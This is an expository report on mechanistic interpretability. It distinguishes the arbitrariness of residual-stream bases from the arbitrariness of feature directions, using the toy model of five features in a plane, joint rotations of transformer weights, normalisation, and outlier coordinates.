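# Arbitrary coordinates and non-arbitrary feature directions in neural networks

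## Two claims about what is arbitrary in a network's activations

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a trained neural network to work out how it produces its output. When a language model processes text, each layer turns one list of numbers, called an activation vector, into another. A list of two numbers, such as (3, 1), represents a point on a plane, or the arrow from the origin to that point. A list of *d* numbers does the same in a space of *d* dimensions, called the activation space. Some of the structure that researchers find in this space belongs to the network, and some belongs only to the coordinates used to store the activations. Two claims about which is which are easy to confuse.

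Most current language models are transformers, and the best-studied activation vector in a transformer is the residual stream. Each token (a word or piece of a word) has its own residual stream vector, which every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. For example, an early layer might add a signal that marks the sentence as French, and a much later layer can detect that signal with a weighted sum. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

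Writing a vector as numbers requires axes. An orthonormal basis is a set of *d* mutually perpendicular arrows of length one that serve as axes for a *d*-dimensional space. On a sheet of paper, "east" and "north" form one such basis, and "north-east" and "north-west" form another. The point with coordinates (3, 1) in the first basis has coordinates of about (2.83, −1.41) in the second, but its position and its distance from the origin, √10, are the same in both.

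### Features, superposition and dictionaries

A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". The common working assumption is that each feature has its own direction in activation space, and that the activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Word embeddings, the vectors that represent words, are the standard illustration. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" gives roughly a gender direction, which also separates "king" from "queen".

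There is no settled definition of "feature". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offers three candidates without committing to any. It also notes that "cat" and "car" intuitively look like two features, while "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" look like mixtures of features. The second claim is, roughly, that nothing in a network supports this intuition.

Features are usually sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Most tokens, for example, do not refer to Martin Luther King. Only *d* directions can be mutually perpendicular in *d* dimensions, but a network can store more than *d* features if their directions overlap slightly, because features that rarely occur together rarely interfere with each other. This is called superposition. The smallest case stores two features in a single number, equal to the strength of the first minus the strength of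 the second. A positive value then indicates the first feature, and a negative value the second. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) works through this case for features that are simply on or off. A decoder that sets negative values to zero recovers both features exactly unless both are on at once, in which case they cancel and the decoder outputs zero for both. If each feature is independently on for one input in a hundred, both are on for one input in ten thousand.

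A set of feature directions is called a dictionary. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) states the usual assumption that every activation that occurs is close to a sum of at most *k* dictionary directions, each with a strength of zero or more. An activation's list of strengths, mostly zeros, is its sparse code. Researchers estimate dictionaries with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that they train to rebuild each activation from a few directions.

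*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, uses the phrase "overcomplete linear basis" for a dictionary with more directions than dimensions. In ordinary linear algebra, this is a contradiction, because a basis gives every vector exactly one set of coordinates. Five directions in a plane give every point infinitely many, and only the requirement of sparsity favours one of them over the rest. Calling a dictionary a basis can suggest that whatever is true of bases is also true of dictionaries, which would make the inference examined below look harmless.

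### The claims, and the slip from one to the other

Claim A is that no orthonormal basis of the residual stream is canonical. Applying any single rotation to every residual-stream vector, and changing the weights that read from and write to the stream to match, leaves the network's function unchanged. That function therefore gives no reason to prefer the old axes to the new ones.

Claim B is that no set of feature directions is canonical. For any dictionary that describes a network's activations, the activations and weights support another dictionary with different directions equally well.

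Elhage and colleagues argued for claim A in 2021 from the linearity of the stream. Layers read it and write to it through matrices, and one can rotate all the matrices together without changing what the network computes. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) still treats this as the established position. Claim A concerns only the network's computation, so the stored axes can still look unusual. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023), Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found that training gives a few coordinates enormous values, and they tentatively attributed this to the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training.

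Claim A does not imply claim B. The mistaken inference is that because a rotation can carry any direction onto any other without changing anything that matters, no direction differs from any other, and so the choice of feature directions is arbitrary too. Some correct sentences can be misread this way. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) states that "every direction in the residual stream should be equivalent with respect to rotation". The next sentence there makes clear that the weights rotate too, which is claim A. The paper later argues that one direction in the stream, that of the model's own prediction, supplies a privileged frame of reference, so equivalence under rotation was evidently not meant to imply that all directions in a given network are alike.

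The inference fails because the rotation also moves everything else. If it moves the "French" direction to where the "past tense" direction was, it also moves the "past tense" direction and the weights that respond to French.

If a mapmaker redraws the grid on a map at an angle, every town gets a new grid reference and the old references no longer work. But the towns haven't moved, the distances between them are the same, and each road still leads to the same place. The grid corresponds to the orthonormal basis, the towns to the feature directions, and the roads to the weights that read them. The freedom to choose a basis is no reason to think that the feature directions could equally well be different.

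Let *x* be an activation, *v* the weights that a later step applies to it, and *R* the rotation. Before the rotation, the later step computes the weighted sum *v*·*x*. Afterwards it computes (*Rv*)·(*Rx*), which is the same number because rotations preserve lengths and angles. For the same reason, the angle between two feature directions *w*₁ and *w*₂ stays the same.

Unlike a surveyor, who knows where the towns are, researchers have to infer a network's feature directions. The evidence may fit several quite different sets of directions. If so, claim B is true, or at least true of some networks and methods, but for a reason unrelated to rotating the axes.

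Claim B can also hold without claim A. The hidden units in a transformer's MLP layers (the layers that apply a simple nonlinear function to each number separately) have axes that cannot be rotated freely, so the counterpart of claim A is false there. Two different overcomplete dictionaries can still fit those hidden activations equally well.

### Two operations that share a name

Part of the confusion comes from the phrase "changing the basis", which people use for two different things.

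One is the global rotation just described, applied to activations, weights and dictionary together. If a dictionary *D* rebuilds the activation *x* from the sparse code *z*, so that *x* ≈ *Dz*, then the rotated dictionary *RD* rebuilds the rotated activation *Rx* from the same code, with the same reconstruction error and sparsity. *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimizers, explains that the embeddings, all the layers and the output matrix must share a single *R*, or the network's function changes. When they do, the rotation only describes the same network and dictionary in new coordinates, so it never produces a rival dictionary.

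The other operation leaves the activations and weights unchanged and replaces *D* with a different dictionary *D*′. This changes the code, and it can also change how well the sum matches the activation, how many directions the sum uses, and whether those directions line up with anything a later layer reads. Claim B gains support if *D*′ does as well as *D* on all of these and loses support if it does worse. Rotating the dictionary while leaving the activations in place is an example of this operation, and there is no reason to expect it to be harmless. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports a natural instance, in which a dictionary that fits one trained transformer reconstructs the activations of a separately trained twin worse than a constant guess would, until a single rotation aligns the two models.

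How much the second operation can reveal depends on what counts as evidence. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) points to a limitation of the standard SAE training objective, which rewards sparse reconstruction of one layer's activations and ignores the weights that produced those activations or will act on them. Two dictionaries can therefore score equally on the objective, and look tied to a researcher who has only the activations, even though the next layer's weights line up with only one of them. The other dictionary is then not an equally good alternative. This counts somewhat against claim B but does not refute it, since some further dictionary might do as well by every measure.

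### Invariant, equivariant, identifiable

A quantity is invariant under a transformation if it stays the same, and equivariant if it changes with the transformation in a known way. Under a global rotation *R*, the network's output, the length of an activation, and the angle between two feature directions are invariant. Feature directions are equivariant, since *w* becomes *Rw*. The value of a single coordinate is neither invariant nor equivariant. Entry 17 may be large before a rotation but not after it, and no single new entry corresponds to the old one, because a general rotation spreads it over all of them.

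Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, tested the difference on real models with a milder transformation that reorders the coordinates and flips some of their signs. Entry 17 in one copy of a model can be minus entry 203 in another copy that computes the same function. Steering vectors, which researchers add to the activations to change a model's behaviour, kept their effects to within 0.0001 when Sweeney transformed them along with the model. The lists of the ten largest coordinates before and after the transformation had no index in common when compared without conversion. A steering vector or a list of important coordinates from one copy therefore has to be converted before it can be used with another.

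Something is identifiable up to a set of changes if the evidence determines it except for those changes. For example, a photograph with no scale bar can determine a building's shape but not its size. Shi and colleagues define identification of feature directions as recovering them from samples of the activations "up to permutation, sign, and scale". Permutation is the order in which the dictionary lists its entries, which is arbitrary. Scale is arbitrary because doubling a direction's length and halving its strength leaves its contribution to the sum unchanged. Reversing a direction and negating its strength also leaves the contribution unchanged, but this is possible only if strengths may be negative. In the example of two features in a single number, the two directions are exactly opposite, so if strengths could be negative, one direction could represent both features and the distinction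 between them would disappear. If strengths must be zero or more, as in the definition of a dictionary above, the sign is not arbitrary, because a negative strength can't compensate for reversing the direction.

Denying claim B means holding that the evidence fixes the feature directions up to order and scale, and also up to a common rotation when comparing copies of a model with different coordinates. Within one stored copy there is no rotation ambiguity, because the activations have definite positions. Being able to read off a feature's strength is a weaker result, and Shi and colleagues point out that this can be possible even when the underlying dictionary remains undetermined. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises against understanding an SAE as revealing "the" unique feature basis, and remarks that the order of the dictionary's columns is arbitrary. The advice may well be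 sound, but the arbitrary order doesn't support claim B, because reordering the columns leaves the directions unchanged.

### Privileged bases and polysemantic neurons

In some layers the axes do matter. Elhage and colleagues' "Toy Models of Superposition" calls a basis privileged when something about the architecture makes its directions special and so encourages features to align with them. The usual cause is an activation function such as the ReLU, which replaces each negative coordinate with zero. Applying the ReLU to (1, −1) gives (1, 0). If (1, −1) is first rotated counterclockwise by 45 degrees, it becomes roughly (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. The ReLU's effect therefore depends on the axes along which it is applied. Transformer MLP layers have a privileged basis, but the residual stream and word embeddings do not. The paper uses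 the word "neuron" only for the axes of a privileged basis.

A privileged basis gives features an incentive to align with the axes, but the paper cautions, "This doesn't necessarily mean they will," and they often do not. Meaningful directions can also exist without a privileged basis. The paper's own example is the gender direction in word embeddings, where the axes mean nothing, and it allows for superposition in such spaces too. Even without a privileged basis, a network can have a privileged set of directions. These are directions to which its computation responds differently than to mixtures of them, and there may be more of them than the space has dimensions.

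Interpretability researchers first met the problem in polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) shows one in a vision model that responds to two types of animal face and also to car bodies. Superposition is a leading explanation for such neurons, and people sometimes use the two words as synonyms, but polysemanticity can occur without superposition. Shi and colleagues show this with two features in a plane. If each feature lies along its own axis, each neuron responds to one feature. Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic, yet the directions are still perpendicular and the features don't interfere. Rotation preserves the angles between feature directions, so it can change whether neurons are polysemantic without changing how much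 the directions overlap.

Definitions of superposition vary slightly. Shi and colleagues require overlapping directions and a decoder that can still recover the features, which two non-orthogonal features in a plane could satisfy. This report uses a stricter definition from here on, which also requires more features than dimensions. Under this definition, a rotated basis and superposition call for different remedies. For the pair turned by 45 degrees, finding the right axes is enough. Recovering five features in a plane requires a dictionary of more than two directions, because any basis for the plane has only two.

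## Five features in a plane, rotated

One network is small enough that anyone can test both claims on it by hand. Elhage and colleagues introduced it in their 2022 paper on superposition. It compresses a list of feature strengths and then tries to restore the list. The input *x* contains *n* strengths. A matrix *W* with *m* rows and *n* columns, where *m* is smaller than *n*, turns *x* into a hidden vector *h* = *Wx* with only *m* entries. The output is

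*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*) = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*).

Column *i* of *W*, written *w*ᵢ, is the direction of feature *i*, so *h* is a sum of feature directions weighted by their strengths. To read feature *i* with the transposed matrix *W*ᵀ, the network computes the weighted sum *w*ᵢ·*h*, adds the bias *b*ᵢ, and applies the ReLU. When the bias is negative, this is a threshold readout, meaning that weighted sums below a cut-off have no effect on the output. Elhage and colleagues reused *W* for this step partly to remove any doubt about which hidden direction belongs to which feature. The experimenters also make up the features, so they can check every answer.

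### When the pentagon appears

In the training data, each feature has strength zero with probability *S*, the sparsity, and otherwise a random strength between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared difference between *x* and *x*′, weighted by each feature's importance.

The first experiment had five features of unequal importance and two hidden dimensions. With dense features, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At sparsity *S* = 0.8 it stored the four most important features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at *S* = 0.9 it stored all five as a pentagon. In a second experiment, with five equally important features each active on 5% of inputs, the pentagon was regular. Elhage and colleagues then changed how often one of the five occurred. The other directions moved away from that feature's direction when it became more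 frequent and toward it when it became rarer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best solution switched to two opposite pairs, and the rarer feature was not stored. Gradient descent often stopped at a worse arrangement, so they trained each network several times and kept the one with the lowest loss.

The ReLU is the reason it can be useful to fit five feature directions into a plane. If only one feature is active, a negative weighted sum for any other feature causes no error, because the ReLU turns it into zero. A small positive sum also causes no error if the bias pushes it below zero. Errors occur only when directions are too close together. Elhage and colleagues compare the result to the Thomson problem in physics, the problem of finding how electrons that repel each other would spread out on a sphere.

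Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, derived the exact loss for the limiting case in which exactly one feature is active at a time. They proved that the regular pentagon, with vectors of length 1.170 and biases of −0.282, is a critical point, where the loss has zero slope in every direction. Their formula gives a loss of about 0.016 for the pentagon, compared with 0.067 for two opposite pairs that leave out the fifth feature.

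The rest of the example uses vectors of length one and a bias of −0.309 to simplify the arithmetic. Training would not settle on these values. With them, the model returns most strengths 0.309 too low, and its loss of about 0.076 is worse than that of the opposite pairs. The angles, which matter below, are unchanged.

### One active feature

Place *w*₁ at 0 degrees and the others at 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees. If feature 1 alone is active at strength 1, then *h* = *w*₁ = (1, 0). The weighted sum for each feature is the cosine of the angle between its direction and *w*₁, which gives

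1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309.

The two neighbours of feature 1 get a false signal of 0.309 each. Adding the bias of −0.309 gives 0.691, 0, −1.118, −1.118, 0. The ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, leaving only feature 1, at 0.691. The pentagon is symmetrical, so the same happens for each of the other four features.

The solution of Chen and colleagues accepts some false signal in neighbouring features in exchange for returning middling strengths far more accurately than the unit vectors do. A strength of 0.5 comes out as 0.40 instead of 0.19. The false signal appears only when feature 1 is stronger than about two thirds. At full strength, feature 1 comes out as 1.088 and each neighbour shows a false 0.141.

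### Rotating everything together

Now apply a rotation *R* to the whole network by replacing *W* with *RW*. The hidden vectors turn, and so do the directions that read them, because both come from *W*. The output depends on *W* only through the product *W*ᵀ*W*, and

(*RW*)ᵀ(*RW*) = *W*ᵀ*R*ᵀ*RW* = *W*ᵀ*W*,

since *R*ᵀ*R* is the identity matrix for every rotation. The biases stay as they are, because each one belongs to a feature and not to a hidden coordinate.

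Rotating the plane by 36 degrees moves *w*₁ from (1, 0) to (0.809, 0.588) and *w*₂ from (0.309, 0.951) to (−0.309, 0.951). Their dot product is now 0.809 × (−0.309) + 0.588 × 0.951 = 0.309, the same as before. The rotation preserves the other dot products too, so the network gives the same output for every input.

This is claim A in its simplest form. The loss is also the same for every orientation of the pentagon, so, as Chen and colleagues point out, every critical point in the plane belongs to a continuous family of critical points with the same loss. Elhage and colleagues had to rotate their trained solutions to a common orientation before comparing them in a plot.

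### Turning only the dictionary

Suppose instead that the network and its hidden vectors stay fixed, and someone proposes an alternative dictionary, the same pentagon rotated by 36 degrees. Its directions *u*₁ to *u*₅ lie at 36, 108, 180, 252 and 324 degrees. The rotated network used these same five vectors, and they were the right directions there because its activations had rotated too.

Feature 1 still produces the hidden vector (1, 0), but no direction in the rival dictionary points that way. The nearest are *u*₁ and *u*₅, at 36 degrees on either side, and reconstructing (1, 0) takes both, each at strength 0.618. The original dictionary needs one direction at strength 1. Both reconstructions are perfect, so only the length of the sparse code differs.

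A threshold reader along *u*₁ with the same bias gets a weighted sum of 0.809 from each of features 1 and 2, since *u*₁ lies halfway between their directions. After the bias, it outputs 0.5 for each. Changing the threshold can't separate the two features, because their sums are equal.

| What turns | Directions needed to rebuild feature 1 | First reader's output for feature 1 | First reader's output for feature 2 |
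|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | one, at 1 | 0.691 | 0 |
| Activations and readers, by 36° | one, at 1 | 0.691 | 0 |
| Dictionary and readers only, by 36° | two, at 0.618 each | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dictionary and readers only, by 72° | one, at 1 | 0 | 0.691 |

In the last row, a turn of 72 degrees puts *u*₁ where *w*₂ was, *u*₂ where *w*₃ was, and so on around the pentagon. This is harmless because the set of directions stays the same and only the numbering changes. For any angle between 0 and 72 degrees, every feature needs two directions in the rival dictionary.

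The pentagon turned by 36 degrees is the original with every arrow reversed. Its direction *u*₃ lies at 180 degrees, opposite *w*₁, so a code that allowed negative strengths could rebuild feature 1 with a single entry, *u*₃ at −1. Requiring strengths to be zero or more rules this out, and so does a threshold reader, which ignores negative sums. The requirement is not needed at other angles. After a turn of 18 degrees, for example, feature 1 takes two directions, with strengths 0.851 and 0.325, and no single direction can rebuild it, whatever the sign.

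Inputs with one active feature produce hidden vectors on five line segments from the origin, one for each feature. A dictionary that reconstructs each of these vectors from a single direction must have a direction along every segment. This determines the five directions, but not their order or the length of each dictionary vector. The argument needs inputs with a single active feature, and the general conditions under which sparse data determine a dictionary are more demanding.

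### Two features at once

Suppose features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1. Their directions are 144 degrees apart, and *w*₁ + *w*₃ is 0.618 times *w*₂. The weighted sum for feature 2 is then 0.618, which leaves 0.309 after the bias. The weighted sums for features 1 and 3 are only 0.191 each, so the threshold sets them to zero. The output is 0.309 for feature 2, which is absent, and zero for the two features that are present.

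The hidden vector *h* is identical to the one that feature 2 produces alone at strength 0.618, so no function of *h* can tell the two inputs apart. Preferring sparse codes makes the problem worse here, because the code with one active direction is the wrong one.

Half of the pairs behave like this. The other half are adjacent features, which do much better. If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, each adds 0.309 to the other's weighted sum, which exactly offsets the bias, and the output is 1 for both and 0 for the rest. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks on features that tend to occur together, the networks gave those features perpendicular directions if there was room and put them side by side if there was not. Features that never occur together ended up opposite each other.

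How well the pentagon works therefore depends on how rarely features are active together. When each of the five is active on 5% of inputs, about 77% of inputs contain no active feature, 20% contain one, and 2.3% contain two or more. Among inputs with at least one active feature, then, one in ten has two or more. When each feature is active on 10% of inputs, that proportion is one in five, and at 20% it is nearly two in five. This is probably why the network in the first experiment used opposite pairs instead at *S* = 0.8. With two pairs on perpendicular axes, only features in the same pair can interfere, so four of the six possible two-feature combinations cause no interference.

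With fewer directions, more features could also be active at once without ambiguity. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* gives an example with red, green and blue at 120 degrees to one another. Each mixture of at most two colors has its own point in the plane, but a mixture of all three can share a point with another mixture. For example, a dark red (one third red and nothing else) lands on the same point as a salmon made of full red and two thirds each of green and blue. In the pentagon, even mixtures of two features can share a point.

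These collisions make individual codes ambiguous, but they don't by themselves make the dictionary ambiguous. The vector for features 1 and 3 together falls on the segment for feature 2, which is already a direction in the dictionary. Features that often occur together are a more serious problem. If 1 and 2 usually appeared together, many hidden vectors would lie near 36 degrees, and a direction there would start to look like a feature. Something similar happens in training. When Elhage and colleagues used three pairs of features whose members were always active together, and made the pairs less sparse, the network merged each pair into a single direction and discarded the difference between its members. The merged direction is then the correct dictionary entry, and the two original features no longer have separate entries.

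### Without the ReLU

Without the ReLU, the output when only feature 1 is active is 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309, plus the biases. No choice of biases can correct this, because each bias shifts its output by the same amount on every input. For example, raising feature 3's output by 0.809 would make it correct in this case but wrong when no feature is active.

For this linear network, Elhage and colleagues give a simplified loss, which with equal importance reads

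Σᵢ (1 − |*w*ᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (*w*ᵢ·*w*ⱼ)².

The first sum is the loss from leaving features out, and the second is the loss from interference. Storing two features perpendicularly and dropping three gives a loss of 3. The unit pentagon has a loss of 7.5, all from interference. Shrinking the pentagon's vectors to length 0.632 lowers its loss to 3, the same as storing two perpendicular features. Infinitely many solutions have a loss of 3, including networks that store two mixtures of all five features. None has a lower loss, which agrees with Elhage and colleagues' conclusion that a linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions. If the features differ in importance, the best solution stores the two most important. Changing the sparsity doesn't break the tie, because the best linear solutions are the same at every level of sparsity.

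The rival dictionary also stops being worse. The five directions of a regular pentagon satisfy

*h* = (1/2.5) Σᵢ (*w*ᵢ·*h*) *w*ᵢ

for every point *h* in the plane. In words, take the five weighted sums, multiply each direction by its own sum, add up the results and divide by 2.5, and the original vector comes back. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* uses this property, which makes the directions a "tight frame", to explain why such sets are convenient for storage. But the formula holds for a regular pentagon at any angle. Anyone who rebuilds activations this way gets a perfect result from the dictionary turned by 36 degrees, or by 11, and has no grounds for choosing between them.

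If the five features are independent and equally variable, the hidden vectors vary by the same amount in every direction of the plane. Principal component analysis, which looks for the directions of greatest variation, therefore can't single out any direction either. Judged only by weighted sums and variances, claim B is true of this network. The evidence against it comes from the threshold and the sparsity of the features.

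### Larger and less regular cases

The proof that a joint rotation changes nothing does not depend on the pentagon, so it holds for any *W* of any size. The rest of the argument relied on the pentagon's regular arrangement. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, uses five directions in a pentagon to illustrate superposition, and it is fair to ask how much of this illustration applies to larger networks.

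Some of this geometry also appears in a larger version of the same toy model. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and measured what share of a dimension each feature received. The shares clustered at particular fractions, including 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles and 2/5 for pentagons. Each shape occupied its own subspace, perpendicular to the others. The researchers suspected that such an elegant structure was at least partly specific to the toy model.

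Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, studied 10,000 equally important features, with an average of 50 active at a time. In narrow networks the features split into two groups, one with vectors of appreciable length and one with vectors close to zero, although every feature had the same statistics. Presumably the random starting weights determined which features fell into which group. A feature whose vector is close to zero effectively has no direction for a researcher to find. As the width grew, more features had vectors of appreciable length, until at a critical width all of them did. That width grows roughly as *E* log(*n*/*E*), where *E* is the average number of active features and *n* is the total number. For 50 out of 10,000, it is about 265 times a constant that depends on the spread of the feature strengths.

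In such networks the overlaps are small, and the features don't need to form a polygon. By the formula that Guo and colleagues use for the least possible overlap, 10,000 equal vectors in 1,000 dimensions can have a typical overlap of about 0.03, compared with 0.61 in the pentagon. Having two features active together does much less harm when each adds only 0.03 to the other's weighted sum, and many must be active at once to push an absent feature over its threshold.

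*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* examines how many features can be active at once under the same formula, ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*), when each of *n* features is simply on or off. The formula succeeds if its output is positive for exactly the active features. If it must succeed for every combination of *k* active features, and all pairs of directions overlap equally, *k* can be of the order of √*d* in *d* dimensions. If occasional failures on random inputs are acceptable, the expected number of active features can be of the order of *d*/log *n*, which is far larger when *d* is in the thousands. Shi and colleagues report much the same square-root relation. They find that recovering every combination with one linear map requires a number of dimensions that grows almost with the square of the number of active features. These results concern the false readings in the last example.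 They assume the feature directions are already known and don't address how to find them.

In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) use *WW*ᵀ to separate groups of features without relying on labels. Renumbering the features shuffles the entries of *W*ᵀ*W*, so two copies of one arrangement can look unrelated, but it leaves *WW*ᵀ unchanged. In their example, rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails form an opposite pair on a perpendicular axis. *WW*ᵀ stretches vectors in the plane by a factor of 1.5 and vectors along the axis by 2, which separates the two groups. For a lone pentagon, though, *WW*ᵀ stretches vectors in every direction by 2.5, and it is identical for the original and for the rival turned by 36 degrees. It can show that five features share a plane but not where in the plane they point.

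Real features are also correlated, which breaks the regularity. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues trained the toy model on text, with one feature for each of 10,000 common words and a strength of 1 if the word occurred in a passage. The features for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, because neighbouring months tend to occur in the same passages. The overlap between "December" and "Christmas" produced interference that helped the network reconstruct "Christmas", whereas in the pentagon interference was only something to remove.

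A linear decoder recovered the months almost perfectly, accounting for 98% of their variation. In a network with 800 dimensions, by a looser standard of 50%, the 522 most frequent words were linearly recoverable and 4,073 others needed the nonlinearity. The threshold therefore matters less for recovering the frequent words, which weakens the argument that it singles out their directions. Their weights still have definite directions, but the case that these directions are privileged has to rely more on those weights and on how sparsely the words occur.

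A circle or a map in activation space need not be superposition. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to judge the relative position of US cities, such as whether Seattle lies north-west of Denver. A linear probe could read off the coordinates of unseen cities, and the network's accuracy fell only from 98% to 93% when the experimenters kept the plane of those coordinates and removed all other directions, over 90% of the total. A dictionary with one direction for each of the 1,000 cities would be a mistake here, because the network represents two continuous quantities and the cities are points on the resulting map.

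## Rotating a trained transformer and its outlier coordinates

The pentagon network has a single weight matrix, so one multiplication rotates it. In a transformer, many matrices write to the residual stream or read from it, and rotating the stream means changing all of them together. The embedding matrix writes the first version of each token's vector. Each attention layer, which moves information between token positions, reads the stream through three matrices (for its "queries", "keys" and "values") and writes its result through a fourth. Each MLP layer reads through one matrix and writes through another. The output matrix reads the final vector and turns it into a score for every possible next token.

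Under a rotation *R*, every writing matrix *W* becomes *RW* and every reading matrix *W* becomes *WR*ᵀ. Applied to the rotated stream *Rx*, a reading matrix gives *WR*ᵀ*Rx* = *Wx*, the same numbers as before. The nonlinear steps inside the layers act only on these numbers, so their results don't change. If a layer used to add *Wh* to the stream, it now adds *RWh*, and the new total is *Rx* + *RWh* = *R*(*x* + *Wh*). After each layer the stream is the old stream rotated, and the output matrix undoes the rotation.

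Suppose a neuron reads the activation (3, 1) with weights (1, −1), applies a ReLU, and writes its result along (0, 1). It computes 3 − 1 = 2, so the residual stream becomes (3, 3). Rotating the activation, the reading weights and the writing direction by 90 degrees counterclockwise gives (−1, 3), (1, 1) and (−1, 0). The neuron again computes 2, and the stream becomes (−3, 3), which is (3, 3) rotated by 90 degrees. If the activation is rotated but the reading weights stay at (1, −1), the weighted sum is −4, so the ReLU returns zero and the neuron writes nothing.

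All the layers must share one rotation, because adding *Rx* to a differently rotated output would not give a rotated copy of the old sum. *ARO* tests this on a small, randomly initialised transformer of about a million parameters. A shared rotation left the predicted next-token probabilities essentially unchanged. Giving each matrix its own random rotation changed them noticeably, though much less than re-initialising the weights did.

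*Getting Free Bits Back from Rotational Symmetries in LLMs* (He, Flamich and Hernández-Lobato, 2024) uses this kind of freedom to shrink model files. Rotated copies of a model compute the same function, so a file that records one particular orientation uses bits on a choice that doesn't affect the output. The method was applied to models already compressed by SliceGPT, which inserts extra matrices into the skip connections, the paths that carry the stream past each layer. These matrices let the orientation change from one layer to the next. With two free rotations per block (an attention layer and the MLP layer after it), the files became 3–5% smaller. He and colleagues say that standard transformers lack these symmetries because of the skip connections. This is true of separate rotations for each layer, but standard transformers can still be rotated by a single rotation shared across all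 layers.

### How normalisation limits the free transformations

Transformers usually normalise the stream vector before a layer reads it, and the type of normalisation determines which transformations are free.

If the transformer had no normalisation, any invertible linear map *M* could replace the rotation and leave the output unchanged, as Elhage and colleagues noted in their 2023 paper on privileged bases. Matrices that write to the residual stream would become *MW*, and matrices that read from it would become *WM*⁻¹. Such a map can stretch the space and change the angle between two feature directions, so those angles would be as arbitrary as the coordinates. Only the weighted sums computed by the reading matrices would stay the same.

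RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square (RMS) of its entries and multiplies the result by a learned gain. The RMS depends only on the vector's length, which a rotation preserves. With a single gain for the whole vector, RMSNorm(*Rx*) = *R* RMSNorm(*x*), so rotations remain free. A stretch along one axis is no longer free, because it changes the lengths of different vectors by different factors. The only free transformations left are rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, all of which preserve angles. The angles between feature directions are therefore meaningful partly because of the normalisation.

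Many models, including the Llama family, multiply each coordinate by its own gain during normalisation, which makes the operation depend on the axes. If the gains stay there, the only transformations that adjusting the weights can offset, leaving the model's output unchanged, are generally the reorderings and sign flips that Sweeney tested. But the gains can be combined with the reading matrix that follows into a single matrix. This leaves plain RMS normalisation, so adjusting the weights can again offset every rotation.

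LayerNorm also has per-coordinate gains, and it subtracts the mean of the entries. This removes the vector's component along (1, 1, …, 1), so LayerNorm treats that direction differently from the others. According to He and colleagues, SliceGPT removes this dependence by building the subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream. If the entries of every layer's output average to zero, so do the entries of their sum, and LayerNorm has no mean left to subtract. The conditions in *ARO* mention only the gains, but an exact rotation also requires adjusting for the mean subtraction.

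When the same small transformer used LayerNorm without these adjustments, a shared rotation changed its predictions only very slightly. But the network was untrained. LayerNorm gains normally start at one, and training can move some of them far from it, so this test probably provides little information about the gains.

### Rotating a trained model

Elhage and colleagues rotated the 1,280-dimensional residual stream of a trained language model with 200 million parameters. They had replaced LayerNorm with single-gain RMSNorm, which performed identically in their setup. They drew a random rotation and multiplied it into every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream. A rotation in 1,280 dimensions takes 818,560 numbers to specify, and a random one mixes every coordinate with every other.

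The model's test loss was about 3.02 nats (a unit of prediction error). Rotating the model tended to raise the loss by a tiny amount, much less than the difference between models trained from different random starting weights. We should expect a small rounding effect because computers store numbers with limited precision. So for this model, claim A holds in practice as well as in theory.

### Large values in a few coordinates

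The same model's stored axes still look special. Tim Dettmers had reported that certain coordinates of large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate. Elhage and colleagues ran the model on 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens and counted any value above 6 in absolute value as an outlier. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates produced at least one outlier.

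If training did not favor particular axes, this would be very unlikely. A feature with a random direction contributes about 1/√*d* of its length to each coordinate, which is 2.8% for *d* = 1,280, so a large feature would raise many coordinates slightly and none enormously.

To test for this without choosing a threshold, Elhage and colleagues used kurtosis, which measures how much extreme values dominate a set of numbers. It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, and it equals 3 for a normal (Gaussian) distribution. One way to draw a random direction is to draw each entry from a Gaussian and then rescale the vector. If every feature direction is random in this way, an activation is a weighted sum of such vectors, so its 1,280 entries also look Gaussian and their kurtosis should be about 3.

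The kurtosis of the residual stream activations was far higher than 3 in the trained model. When Elhage and colleagues applied a random rotation to the same activations, it fell to almost exactly 3.

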